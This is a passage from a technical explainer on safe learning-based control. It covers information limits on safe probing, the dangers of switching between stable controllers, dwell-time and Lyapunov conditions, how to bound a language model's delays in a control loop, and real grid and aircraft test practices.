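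3. Safety limits the second chance to $\alpha$, so a healthy device goes without commitment with probability at least $\tfrac12e^{-I}-\alpha$.
4. Each time that happens, the agent loses the advantage $G$.

This gives

$$\text{regret}\ \ge\ G\left(\tfrac12e^{-I}-\alpha\right)-\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a small correction for the rare runs that break the limits. With 1 nat, $\tfrac12e^{-1}$ is about 0.18, so the agent loses at least 18% of the advantage before the small corrections. Saligrama sets the permitted risk at $1/T^2$, or one in a million over 1,000 rounds. At that level, $\tfrac12e^{-I}-\alpha$ stays positive until the evidence reaches $2\ln1000-\ln2\approx13.1$ nats.

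| Rounds | Permitted risk | Evidence at which the bound vanishes | Evidence available | Advantage | Loss of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 8.5 nats | 1 nat | 86 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 13.1 nats | 1 nat | 955 | 176 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 17.7 nats | 1 nat | 9,859 | 1,813 |

The 18% is a lower bound from a simplified version of the theorem. With the same numbers, the exact version gives a loss of about 90% of the advantage.

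The result holds for any learning algorithm because processing a record can't add information that helps tell two models apart. A language model and a simple threshold rule face the same limit if they start with the same knowledge. Choosing better probes can't raise the limit either, since $I$ is already the maximum over all safe policies. The theorem doesn't require a linear plant or normally distributed noise, but engineers have to work out $I$, $\alpha$ and $G$ for each system.

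Saligrama also proves that regret grows in proportion to time in a more conventional control problem. The controller regulates a quantity with two actuators but does not know which of them uses up a hidden safety margin. Even perfect measurements of the regulated quantity do not help, because they contain no information about the margin.

### Margin that comes back

The heated tank does not have this problem, because its temperature margin recovers after every probe. A single settled reading at 2 kW provides about 26 nats of evidence to distinguish a gain of 1.2 from a gain of 3, and the agent can repeat the step as often as its budget allows. But if each hot test permanently shortens the heating element's life, evidence that only hot tests can provide is limited in the same way as in Saligrama's device.

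Even slow recovery changes the result. Suppose the device regains 0.05 of margin per round, up to its original level. The available evidence over $T$ rounds is then $1+0.05T$ nats instead of 1. An agent that plans for 1,000 rounds and wants odds of a million to 1 can collect the 13.8 nats it needs in about 260 rounds, then use full power for the rest. Before designing any experiment, engineers should establish which of the plant's margins recover, and how fast.

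Natural disturbances can also supply information without deliberate probing. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, find that for a plant with one state variable, enforcing safety amid enough noise provides "free exploration". For plants with several variables, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, prove that regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$ while each limit holds with a set probability at every step. They assume a linear plant, a known controller that is already safe by some margin, and random disturbances that affect every state variable. The algorithms that expand a safe region also need some safe probe to be informative, and Saligrama's calculation tests whether a particular plant has one.

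### When safe experiments are enough

Plentiful evidence is not sufficient by itself, because the agent must also be able to act on it safely. Saligrama proves that an agent can approach the oracle's performance if rewards are bounded and the experiments meet four conditions:

- The unknown quantity is fixed, and experiments do not change it.
- Each experiment is safe and returns the system to a common state from which the next can start.
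- Repeated experiments keep adding information.
- A small error in the estimate costs only a little performance.

A vehicle that repeatedly brakes before a wall meets all four. It starts each run at distance $D$ from the wall, and the agent chooses its speed, which is also the reward. If full braking slows the vehicle at a rate $\theta$, the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2D\theta}$. Because $\theta$ is unknown, the agent bases the speed on a cautious lower estimate, then brakes fully and measures the deceleration. Braking both keeps the vehicle safe and produces the data, and a reset returns it to the start.

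Saligrama simulated this with $D=1$, a true braking rate of 1, a lowest plausible rate of 0.5 and measurement noise of 0.3. The agent started at a speed of 1.00, and its median speed rose to about 1.27 after 100 stops and 1.39 after 5,000. The safe maximum was 1.41. The agent never hit the wall in 20,000 simulated runs, and the proof shows that the chance of a crash during 5,000 stops is at most one in 25 million.

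The regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T\log T},$$

so a hundred times as many stops cost only a little more than ten times as much in total, and the average loss per stop shrinks towards zero. A controller that always assumed the weakest brakes would lose 0.41 at every stop.

The cautious estimate is essential because a controller that treated its average measurement as exact would overestimate the brakes half the time. More data would make the overestimates smaller but no less likely. With the example's exact stopping limit, such a controller has an 82% chance of at least one crash by its eleventh stop.

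This positive result assumes that there is one unknown number and that its cautious direction is known. Brakes that wear down would violate the first assumption. Saligrama leaves open the case between the two theorems, where evidence grows without limit but more slowly than in proportion to time.

### How much depends on the premises?

Uniform safety requires a list of plausible models. If engineers can rule out wear before the agent starts, the obstacle disappears, but the guarantee no longer holds if they leave out the true model. Adding models to the list can also increase the guaranteed loss. For example, a slightly worn device with $\theta=0.04$ would still run out of margin long before 1,000 rounds at full power, but its signal is so faint that safe probing yields only 0.08 nats. Adding this device to the list raises the guaranteed loss from 176 to about 390.

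An agent can sometimes act usefully even when its list of suspects is long. In another of Saligrama's simulations, a fault pushes one of eight components towards its limit, and the agent can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds before it must act. It then divides its protective action among the remaining suspects, and a shorter list lets it maintain more output. On average it narrowed the list to 3.6 components, and in 100,000 runs it never ruled out the faulty one. Over 1,000 rounds, narrowing the list raised output from 16% to 39% of what an agent that knew which component was faulty could achieve.

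The very small permitted risk also makes it hard for a healthy device to pass. In the headroom example, 1 nat places the average results for healthy and worn devices about 1.4 standard errors apart. To commit wrongly on only one worn device in a million, the agent has to set its threshold 4.75 standard errors from the worn device's average, so only about one healthy device in 2,400 would pass. If the operators accepted a 5% risk, which may be reasonable for a cheap fan but not for a pressure vessel, 41% of healthy devices would pass.

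The theorem does not apply to safety rules that limit the total amount of violation instead of the chance of any violation. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses a combination of settings whose reward and safety cost are unknown linear functions. The agent tries actions that the data have not yet shown to be unsafe, whereas a safety filter allows only actions already shown to be safe. Because some violation is allowed, the agent can explore at the safety boundary in ways that uniform safety forbids. Over $T$ rounds, its lost reward grows only as $\log^2 T$, while its total violation grows roughly as $\sqrt T$.

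An earlier version, *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022), defends this approach for limits where harm increases gradually or engineers have built in a safety factor. Product purity may be such a limit, but the device's margin is not, because a worn device at full power would exceed it in the third round.

The rule for counting violations matters even more when measurements are noisy. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) considers limits that change from round to round and that the agent can measure only with error. If rounds under the limit can offset rounds over it, as with a battery that recharges, an algorithm can keep both regret and the largest net violation over any stretch of rounds low. If every violation counts separately, then for any algorithm, at least one of regret and total violation must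 grow almost in proportion to time in the worst case.

### Evidence from outside the plant

The limit of 1 nat applies to what the agent can learn from this device through this sensor. Other sources can supply the missing evidence, but each requires its own assumptions.

A better sensor may be the simplest remedy. Saligrama compares the sensor above, which responds only while a command is active, with one that measures the remaining margin. Suppose the agent uses commands whose squares add up to 1, then stops. A worn device has lost half its margin and a healthy one none, and that difference remains after the commands stop. With the same noise, each later reading of the margin adds 0.5 nats of evidence, so 28 readings give odds of a million to 1 without another probe. This assumes that the initial margin is known and the errors are independent. A sensor that read 0.5 too high would make a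 worn device look healthy.

Engineers could instead remove the device and test it on a bench, where a failure would do less harm. They must assume that the bench reproduces the plant's loads and cooling, and that the device doesn't change between the test and its return to service. They could also test an identical unit until it fails, which avoids damaging the original but shows the original's condition only if both units have aged in the same way.

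Data from similar devices require an even stronger assumption. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) describes monitoring methods that let a structure with a long record support one with little data, on the premise that they share environments, loads or ageing. Fallah, Toso and Anderson (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control*, calculate what happens when that premise is only roughly true. Leaving aside wrongly grouped systems and corrupted data, their bound on each system's regret has the form

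$$\sqrt{\frac{dT}{m}}+\varepsilon T,$$

where $m$ is the number of similar systems, $d$ depends on the number of inputs and states, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the systems differ. Pooling 25 systems cuts the first term to a fifth of its value for one system. The second term grows with time, and adding more systems does not reduce it.

Judging similarity from data is difficult too. Hvarfner, Daulton and Balandat (2026), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, find that a standard method misjudges the correlation between two tasks even when one response is just a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) chooses which source to take data from by comparing responses to one setting, then assumes that the similarity holds at another setting. *Incremental Data Driven Transfer Identification* (2026) shows that arbitrarily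 combining data from two similar systems can produce a model far from both.

Engineers can safely use data from other plants to choose which probes to try, but they should use it to widen the permitted range only if they can bound the difference between the plants. If tests on a twin tank show a gain of at most 1.3 °C per kilowatt, and the two gains can differ by at most 0.3, the first tank's gain is at most 1.6. Its power limit can then start at 6/1.6, or 3.75 kW, instead of 2 kW. Without such a bound, data from a fleet of healthy devices is weak evidence about whether this one is worn.

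A person may also know what the agent cannot safely find out. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give an example with two untried actions, one of which leads to lasting success and the other to lasting failure. No agent can tell which is which without outside information. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, and they prove that both its loss relative to the mentor and its number of questions grow more slowly than time. The proof assumes that advice carries over between similar situations and that the agent can measure similarity. It also compares the agent only with the mentor, so an operator acting as mentor who wrongly believes the device is healthy would pass that error on to the agent.

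If nobody can help, the agent can decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) proves that agents that may abstain for a safe, fixed reward cannot learn to perform well when every situation is far from what they already know. An agent in that position should keep treating the device as worn and should not use any of its margin on tests that cannot change the decision.

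## Why can switching between two sound controllers be dangerous?

An agent that has learned enough about the plant may switch to a different controller. The new controller may not suit the real plant, even if it suits the agent's model. The handover can also jolt the plant, because the two controllers may command different inputs at that moment. Switching back and forth can even destabilize a plant that each controller alone keeps stable, so testing each controller separately cannot rule out this danger.

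### A controller that does not suit the plant

Suppose a controller for the heated tank changes the power by $k$ kilowatts for each degree of error. Half of any error remains after ten minutes, and each extra kilowatt adds half the gain $\theta$ in that time, so the controller multiplies the error every ten minutes by

$$0.5-\tfrac12k\theta.$$

A fast controller with $k=1.2$ works well when the gain is 1, because it leaves only a tenth of the error, with the opposite sign. If the gain is 3, the same controller turns a 1 °C error into a 1.3 °C error in the opposite direction. A tank that starts 1 °C too cold would pass the 86 °C alarm after 70 minutes.

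Control theorists have developed several ways to choose among controllers when nobody knows the plant exactly. In supervisory switching, as Hespanha and Morse (1999) describe it in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, software runs one model of the plant for each candidate controller. It compares every model's predictions with the measurements and keeps a running total of the squared errors, in which old errors count for less. If $\pi_\sigma$ is the total for the controller in charge and $\pi_q$ the smallest total, the supervisor switches when

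$$(1+h)\,\pi_q\le\pi_\sigma.$$

The constant $h$ prevents a switch when two models predict almost equally well.

This rule does not check whether the new controller would stabilise the plant. It relies on the model with the best predictions leading to the right controller, but the software has tested those predictions only under the current controller. A model may be valid only for a restricted range of controllers, which Anderson lists among the failures that adaptive control had to resolve. The sugar mill's first new controller performed poorly for this reason. Hespanha and Morse prove that all signals stay bounded if the plant matches one of the models and the supervisor's settings are suitable, but a bounded temperature can still be far above the alarm level. The supervisor may therefore insert a destabilising controller and remove it only after the errors have grown.

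Michael Safonov and Tung-Ching Tsao took a different approach, unfalsified control, which needs no plant model. It uses recorded data to work out how each candidate would have performed. Suppose the tank was at 79 °C while the heater added 0.6 kW. The fast controller would have commanded that power if its setpoint had been 79.5 °C. Repeating the calculation for every reading gives a hypothetical setpoint signal $\tilde r$ for each controller. The software then scores the controllers by the size of their inputs $u$ and errors relative to that signal:

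$$\text{score}=\max_{\tau\le t}\frac{\|u\|_\tau^2+\|\tilde r-y\|_\tau^2}{\|\tilde r\|_\tau^2+\alpha}.$$

Here $y$ is the measured output, $\|\cdot\|_\tau^2$ adds up a signal's square up to time $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. A lower score is better, and the software switches when another controller's score is lower by a set amount.

Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, found that this method can replace a good controller with a destabilising one. They simulated an unstable plant, $1/(s-1)$, with two controllers. A gain of 2 stabilises it and a gain of 0.5 does not. The good controller was in charge at the start, and the setpoint followed a sine wave:

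| Minimum time between switches | Number of switches | Total time under the destabilising controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2 | 5 s |
| 1 s | 4 | 7 s |
| 0.1 s | 6 | 2.5 s |

The first switch happens because the destabilising controller has the lower score once the start-up effects fade, about 2 compared with about 5 for the good controller. It would have needed a setpoint signal about three times as large to produce the same data, so its inputs and errors look small in proportion. When the plant started further from rest, the destabilising controller stayed in use for 20 seconds and its command passed 7,000. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that no single limit on this time covers all starting conditions.

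*Safe Adaptive Switching Control* (Stefanovic and Safonov, 2008) defines scores that detect evidence of instability, so the software can eventually reject a destabilising controller. But that evidence may appear only after the controller has started to destabilise the plant.

Anderson, Brinsmead and colleagues (2001), in *Multiple model adaptive control with safe switching*, aim to keep destabilising controllers out in the first place. Their method limits each change of controller with the Vinnicombe metric, which measures how different two controllers are when they operate in a feedback loop. Anderson and Gevers, in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, propose the same kind of limit to prevent very large signals before an adaptive controller settles. For two controllers that simply multiply the error by positive constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, the distance is

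$$\delta=\frac{|k_1-k_2|}{\sqrt{1+k_1^2}\,\sqrt{1+k_2^2}}.$$

The new controller is certain to stabilise the plant if this distance is smaller than the stability margin of the current loop. If the tank has a gain of 3 and a gentle controller with $k=0.33$, the margin is about 0.45, in units of kilowatts and degrees. The rule therefore allows a move to $k=0.6$, which has a distance of 0.22, but not a move to the fast controller, which has a distance of 0.53.

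Engineers can estimate the margin from data collected while the gentle controller is running, without trying the new controller. The protection is only as reliable as that estimate, and the agent has to repeat the estimate after every change. At $k=0.6$ the margin falls to about 0.24, so the next step must be smaller.

Safe switching is therefore the only one of these methods that tests stability before inserting a controller. For an AI agent, engineers can do part of this testing in advance by whitelisting only controllers that stabilise every plausible plant. For gains up to 3, those are the controllers with $k$ below 1.

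### The jolt at handover

Many controllers keep a memory of past errors, which lets them hold the heater at the right power even when the current error is zero. Suppose cold feed is entering the tank and the old controller is adding 1.5 kW to keep it at 80 °C. A new controller with an empty memory would measure no error and add nothing. With a gain of 2 °C per kW, the tank would begin to cool towards 77 °C until the new controller had built up its own memory.

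Bumpless transfer avoids this by making the new controller's first command equal to the old one's last. If the new controller commands $ke+m$, where $e$ is the current error and $m$ the memory, the software sets

$$m=u_{\text{old}}-ke.$$

In Hespanha and Morse's design, the candidate controllers share one memory instead. Each sets only how fast the input changes, so switching cannot make the input jump.

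The new controller can be unsuitable even when the handover is smooth. With a gain of 3, the fast controller could start at the right power and still drive the tank past its alarm threshold after the next small disturbance.

### How two stable controllers can make a plant unstable

The tank's simplified model has only one changing quantity, its temperature. If every controller reduces the size of the error every ten minutes, switching between them in any order does too. This reasoning can fail when a plant has two or more changing quantities, such as temperature and stored heat.

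Lecture slides from TU Delft give an example in which two controllers produce these closed loops:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&10\\-100&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&100\\-10&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The state $(x,y)$ records how far two quantities are from their targets, and each matrix determines how the state changes. Both matrices have eigenvalues of $-1\pm31.6j$, so under either controller the state spirals in towards the target. The first spiral is about three times as tall as it is wide, and the second is about three times as wide as it is tall. Switching every quarter turn, which takes about 0.05 seconds, combines the long directions of both:

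1. From $(1,0)$, the first controller takes the state to about $(0,-3)$.
2. The second controller takes it from there to about $(-9,0)$.
3. The first controller returns and takes it to about $(0,27)$.

Without damping, each quarter turn would multiply the state's distance from its target by $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. Damping reduces this factor to about 3.01. After 20 quarter turns, which take about one second, the distance has grown by a factor of nearly four billion. The state does not jump at any switch, so bumpless transfer would not help.

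A simple selection rule can make switching dangerous. TU Delft's example uses the first controller when $x$ and $y$ have opposite signs and the second when they have the same sign. Swapping the two controllers in this rule instead shrinks the state's distance from the origin to about 0.3 of its previous value every quarter turn. Switching every half turn, about ten times a second, is also harmless because each half turn returns the state to the line it started on.

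A few successful trials of rapid switching are therefore weak evidence of safety. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) states that even a plant that is stable under every repeating switching pattern may not be stable under arbitrary switching.

### How long must each controller stay in charge?

A Lyapunov function for each controller gives a safe waiting time. For this example, let

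$$V_1=10x^2+y^2,\qquad V_2=x^2+10y^2.$$

Under the first controller, $\dot x=-x+10y$ and $\dot y=-100x-y$, so

$$\dot V_1=20x(-x+10y)+2y(-100x-y)=-20x^2-2y^2=-2V_1.$$

The $xy$ terms cancel. The same calculation for the second controller gives $\dot V_2=-2V_2$, so each function decays exponentially at a rate of 2 per second while its own controller is active.

At a switch the state stays the same, but the relevant function changes. Since $V_1\le10V_2$ and $V_2\le10V_1$, the new value is at most ten times the old one. If $V$ denotes the function for the controller in charge, then after $N$ switches in $T$ seconds,

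$$V(T)\le10^Ne^{-2T}V(0).$$

Hespanha and Morse limit the number of switches in any period of length $T$ to

$$N\le N_0+\frac{T}{\tau_a},$$

where $\tau_a$ is the average dwell time, and $N_0$, the chatter bound, allows a few switches in quick succession. Substituting this limit gives

$$V(T)\le10^{N_0}\exp\!\left[-\left(2-\frac{\ln10}{\tau_a}\right)T\right]V(0).$$

The exponent is negative if $\tau_a>\ln(10)/2$, or about 1.15 seconds. Hespanha and Morse prove that a long enough average dwell time also exists for other collections of stable linear controllers, provided their decay rates stay above a positive minimum and their matrices stay within bounds.

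This is a sufficient condition, but in the example it is close to the true limit. If the agent switches every 23 quarter turns (about 1.14 seconds), the state still grows by almost 1% each time.

The guarantee that the plant eventually settles does not limit how far it strays first. With a chatter bound of 3, the agent could make three switches within a fifth of a second and push the state to about 82 times its original distance. A fixed dwell time would prevent such a burst, but even one badly timed switch can multiply the distance by 9. Engineers must therefore also check that the largest possible swing stays inside the safety limits.

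A dwell time (the wait between switches) that works in tests as a fixed minimum may not be long enough as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. Different controllers may also need different dwell times. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) describes a mode-dependent average dwell time, which would let a controller that settles the plant quickly hand over sooner than a slow one.

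Software can also decide whether to switch by checking the state instead of a timer. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) proves that the state stays close to its target if it starts close enough and, whenever a controller returns, its own Lyapunov function is lower than when it last left. In the quarter-turn pattern, $V_1$ is about 9 when the first controller leaves and about 820 when it is due to return, so software that recorded both values would refuse the switch. This check requires measurements of the whole state and a correct Lyapunov function, while a timer needs neither during operation.

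### Hysteresis instead of a timer

A supervisor can also slow its switching by requiring a clear advantage before each change. Eslami and Yu consider a score $\eta$ that favours controller 1 when it is high and controller 2 when it is low. The supervisor selects controller 1 when $\eta\ge h$ and controller 2 when $\eta\le-h$. Between those values, it keeps the current controller, a rule called hysteresis.

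Suppose the score has just reached $h$. Before the supervisor can switch back, the score has to fall to $-h$, a distance of $2h$. If it can change by at most $M$ per second, the time between switches is at least

$$\tau_h=\frac{2h}{M}.$$

To guarantee 1.15 seconds with a score that changes by at most 0.5 per second, $h$ must be at least 0.29.

The derivation requires a score that changes smoothly and at a limited speed, but a language model may recommend controller 1 and, seconds later, give controller 2 an entirely different score. Hysteresis then does not guarantee any waiting time between switches, so a separate timer has to enforce it. Eslami and Yu also assume that the plant and the agent's variables stay within a bounded region, which engineers must establish separately.

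Hespanha and Morse's supervisor has a different form of hysteresis, because it compares the ratio of two error totals. With $m$ candidate controllers and old errors fading at a rate of $2\lambda$, they prove an average dwell time of

$$\tau_a=\frac{\ln(1+h)}{2\lambda m}.$$

Doubling the number of candidates halves this guaranteed time. An agent that adds controllers to the list therefore weakens the protection unless the software also raises $h$ or lowers $\lambda$. This result holds even with noise and disturbances, whereas earlier proofs depended on showing that switching eventually stops, which noise usually prevents.

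### One margin for every kind of change

The calculations above assume fixed controllers and immediate feedback. Eslami and Yu (March 2026) extend them to an agent that may also retune controllers, respond late and redesign parts of the system while it is running. Their condition is

$$\gamma>L_\theta\rho+L_d\eta_d+\beta\bar\tau+\frac{\ln\nu_\sigma}{\tau_\sigma}+\frac{\ln\nu_c}{\tau_c}.$$

The left side, $\gamma$, is the rate at which the Lyapunov function falls when the agent changes nothing. Everything on the right uses up part of that margin:

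- **Adaptation:** $\rho$ limits how fast the controller's settings change, and $L_\theta$ measures how strongly those changes affect the Lyapunov function.
- **Redesign:** $\eta_d$ and $L_d$ do the same for goals and other parts of the design that change continuously.
- **Delay:** $\bar\tau$ is the longest total delay, and $\beta$ measures its effect.
- **Switching:** each change of controller can multiply the function by $\nu_\sigma$, and $\tau_\sigma$ is the average time between changes. The last term does the same for changes in how the components connect.

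The proof follows the same steps as the earlier example. Adaptation, redesign and delay slow the decay, and the remaining decay has to outweigh the increases at the switches.

An agent that adapts faster must therefore switch less often. With the constants in Eslami and Yu's example and no delay, the required average dwell time is 1.3 seconds without adaptation and 3.8 seconds at an adaptation rate of 0.5. Above a rate of about 0.76, no dwell time is long enough.

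Eslami and Yu simulated two cases. In the stable case, the adaptation rate was 0.15, the delay 0.03 seconds and the dwell time 4 seconds. In the unstable case, they were 3.5, 0.20 seconds and 0.4 seconds. Each line below subtracts the costs of adaptation, delay and switching from the decay rate:

$$\begin{aligned}0.609-0.120-0.075-0.197&=0.217,\\0.609-2.800-0.500-1.971&=-4.662.\end{aligned}$$

The plant settled in the first simulation and diverged in the second.

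The positive result does not prove stability, however, because the example does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Eslami and Yu took 0.609 from the slowest eigenvalue of one controller's matrix, $A_2$ (a different matrix from the one above). But the simulated plant also contains a delayed term:

$$\dot x(t)=A_\sigma x(t)+A_dx(t-\bar\tau).$$

As the delay shrinks to zero, the relevant matrix becomes $A_2+A_d$, whose slowest eigenvalue is about −0.10. A quadratic Lyapunov function can guarantee a decay rate of at most twice that size, or 0.20. Using 0.20 instead of 0.609 changes the stable case's margin from 0.217 to about −0.19. The plant may well be stable, as the simulation suggests, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

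Eigenvalues don't determine $\nu$ either. The two matrices from TU Delft have identical eigenvalues, but switching between them can multiply the Lyapunov function by 10. Switching between two copies of the same controller, which also have identical eigenvalues, would not raise it at all.

The general theorem also places two conditions on the Lyapunov function that conflict unless the frozen settings are zero. The function must stay positive whenever the adapted settings are not zero, and it must fall towards zero while those settings are frozen. Eslami and Yu's narrower theorem, which covers only adaptation and switching, avoids this conflict by measuring only the plant state. The general theorem could be repaired similarly, by leaving the settings and design variables out of the measure and proving separately that they stay bounded.

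The simulations do not test how adaptation affects stability, because the adapted setting does not appear in the plant's equation. A negative margin also does not by itself predict instability. For example, switching between the TU Delft matrices every half turn gives a margin of about −21, but the state still shrinks. The condition therefore helps identify which changes compete with one another, but engineers should not treat the margin's sign as a warning until they have derived the constants from valid Lyapunov functions.

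### Can engineers bound a language model's delay and errors?

With Eslami and Yu's constants, any total delay above 0.24 seconds uses up the entire margin. A language model that took two seconds to answer would exceed that limit by a factor of about eight. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, also derive a stability condition that combines a minimum average dwell time with limits on delay in the measurements and in the choice of controller.

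In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) recommend keeping the model out of the fast feedback loop. The model chooses targets, limits or controllers every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with its own guarantees keeps running. A slow answer then makes the choice outdated but does not delay the feedback, and if a call to the model fails, the plant keeps its previous settings. Eslami and Yu add all delays together, which overstates the effect of a slow model in this arrangement.

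Errors are harder to bound than delays. Du and Chan write the model's chosen setting as the ideal setting plus an error $\delta$. They assume that there is a limit on how often the error exceeds any given size, and that the controller turns an error of size $|\delta|$ into an input error of at most $L|\delta|$. If the conventional loop can tolerate disturbances of that size, the plant stays close to its target. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, because designers have to justify the assumptions for each application.

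For the tank's setpoint, the second assumption is easy to check. If the model chooses 81 °C instead of 80 °C, the fast controller's power changes by 1.2 kW. But when the model chooses between two controllers, its error can't be small, because it picks either the right one or the wrong one. Du and Chan point out that language models lack the bounded, smooth behaviour that such proofs need, so a slightly different prompt may produce a very different answer. They find that researchers have barely analysed stability when a language model triggers the switches.

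Engineers can avoid part of this problem by imposing limits instead of estimating the model's behaviour. Software outside the agent can cap the speed of retuning, enforce the dwell time and discard answers that arrive too late. These limits fix $\rho$, $\tau_\sigma$ and the delay for any model. Engineers can calculate $\gamma$, $\nu$ and $L_\theta$ from the plant and a fixed list of controllers. If several agents can make changes, they must share the same margin because, as Eslami and Yu note, an agent generally cannot verify the condition alone.

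This approach does not cover a controller that the agent writes during operation, because nobody knows its decay rate or how it interacts with the other controllers. Engineers would have to verify it before adding it to the list. Du and Chan find that the strongest guarantees come from systems in which a language model writes something offline and conventional methods check it before use.

### When waiting is more dangerous than switching

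The argument for a dwell time depends on every controller on the list being stable. If the controller in charge is failing, the timer that prevents harmful switching also delays replacing it. In Dehghani and colleagues' example, a deviation under the destabilising controller becomes six times as large in 3.6 seconds, so a dwell time of 5 seconds could keep that controller in charge until the plant exceeds its limits.

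Nonlinear plants can fail even faster. Hespanha and Morse warn that a forced dwell time can lead to finite escape, in which the state grows without limit within a finite time. For example, a state that starts at 1 and follows $\dot x=x^2$ reaches infinity after one second, before a 1.15-second dwell time ends.

Some stability conditions allow a plant to spend limited time under an unstable controller. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems having stable and unstable subsystems* (2009) describes an earlier approach in which the plant stays under stable controllers long enough to outweigh the time under unstable ones. *Finite-Time Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems with Unstable Modes* (2019) describes a method that requires stable controllers to stay active longer than unstable ones. In Dehghani and colleagues' example, half a second under the good controller undoes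 the growth from each second under the bad one, but it cannot undo damage that occurred when the growth peaked.

In an emergency, a monitor outside the agent should therefore be able to switch to the backup controller immediately, even if the waiting time has not passed and however many switches the agent has already used. The waiting time should apply to the switch back instead.

The TU Delft matrices show how long the backup should stay. Suppose the second controller is the backup, and the monitor removes the first almost as soon as it takes over. The two switches can multiply the Lyapunov function by 100. To offset this before the next attempt, the backup has to run for

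$$\frac{\ln100}{2}\approx2.3\text{ seconds}.$$

If the Lyapunov function can also grow at rate $g$ under the failing controller, and the monitor takes up to $t_d$ seconds to detect the failure, the backup has to run for an extra $gt_d/2$ seconds.

The monitor also has to act while the backup can still keep the plant within its limits. Suppose the state must stay within a distance of 6 from its target. At $(0,-3)$ it is halfway to the limit, but the backup would let it swing out to a distance of about 9. The monitor should therefore check the backup's own function, $V_2=x^2+10y^2$, which is never smaller than the squared distance and falls while the backup is running. If the monitor hands over while $V_2$ is at most 36, the state stays within the limit. At $(0,-3)$, $V_2$ is already 90. The threshold should be set below 36 to allow for measurement errors and the time between checks.

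Bumpless transfer, in which the new controller starts from the old one's last command, can be harmful when a backup replaces a failing controller. If the failing controller has set the tank's heater to full power, the backup should cut the power at once. The tests that establish when the backup can take over must include this abrupt change.

A faulty or noisy monitor could still cause repeated emergency moves. Returning to normal control should therefore require both the full waiting time and a value of $V_2$ much lower than the one that triggered the move. After a second emergency move, the plant should stay under the backup until an engineer has found the cause. The agent may suggest returning to normal control or using a different controller, but it should not be able to reset the count of emergency moves.

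## How are live experiments limited in practice and by rules?

Most of the methods above have run only in simulators. Engineers who experiment on real grids, aircraft and cooling systems have usually relied on simpler safeguards, keeping the test signal small and having a person or an older controller that can take over.

### Probing a power grid

The Western Interconnection is the power grid that serves western North America. Distant groups of its generators can swing against each other, and poorly damped swings can grow into a blackout. To measure the damping, engineers vary the flow on the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line between Oregon and southern California, and record how the rest of the grid responds.

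Bonneville Power Administration's *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025) scheduled tests for 3 June and 9 September 2025, part of an annual series that began in 1999. The agency, which runs much of the transmission grid in the US Pacific Northwest, limited the probe to raising or lowering the power flow on the Pacific DC Intertie (PDCI) by 20 MW. The line must carry more than 1,000 MW during the probe, so its flow changes by less than 2%.

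The 2025 plan starts with two ten-second steps to check the instruments, one 100-second run of the main signal and four short sine waves. About half an hour later, the main signal repeats 12 times over 20 minutes. Averaging the 12 repeats cuts random noise by a factor of about 3.5 without a larger signal. In tests in 2005 and 2006, probes of this size roughly doubled the grid's natural noise but barely interfered with operations. Slides from NASPI (2008), a group that promotes precise grid measurements, show that earlier tests also used short bursts of 125 MW, which the 2025 plan leaves out.

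Staff may start a probe only if the grid is within its operating limits, the oscillation monitor is clear and certain equipment is in service. Damping of the main north–south oscillation must also be above 9%, or above 5% when the link between British Columbia and Alberta is out of service. Damping matters because a rhythmic probe can make an oscillation grow.

People, not algorithms, make the decisions during these tests. The plan has approval lines for four managers, in charge of planning, technical operations and two dispatch centres, but the posted copy is unsigned. On the day of the test, the test director needs a work permit from the dispatcher, and the agency checks with the regional reliability coordinator. An operator at the Oregon end of the line then injects the fixed signal.

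Any disturbance during probing ends the test immediately. The director can also suspend it because of an emergency, poorly damped oscillations, a recent drop in frequency below 59.90 Hz or a peak in the operators' workload. The probe only adds to the scheduled flow, so switching it off is enough to restore normal operation under the usual controllers.

Testing a new controller that reacts to the grid takes more preparation than sending a fixed signal. Before closed-loop tests planned for 2016 on the same line, Trudnowski and Donnelly simulated a damping controller under light and heavy summer conditions to look for unsafe behaviour.

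### Learning an aircraft's behaviour in flight

NASA's Learn-to-Fly project tested whether an aircraft could learn its own aerodynamics in flight, with little ground testing beforehand. Morelli's *Real-Time Global Nonlinear Aerodynamic Modeling for Learn-To-Fly* describes early flights of a remotely piloted aircraft with a wingspan of 3.9 metres. The pilot flew to a suitable flight condition, then held down a button on the throttle to add small automatic movements to the control surfaces. The flight control system added these movements to the pilot's commands before limiting how fast and how far the surfaces could move, so the limits applied to the combined commands.

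In those flights the software only built a model. *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, by Snyder, Bacon and colleagues, describes later flights in which software also used its model to fly the aircraft. It could change the controller's gains and how the work was divided among the control surfaces.

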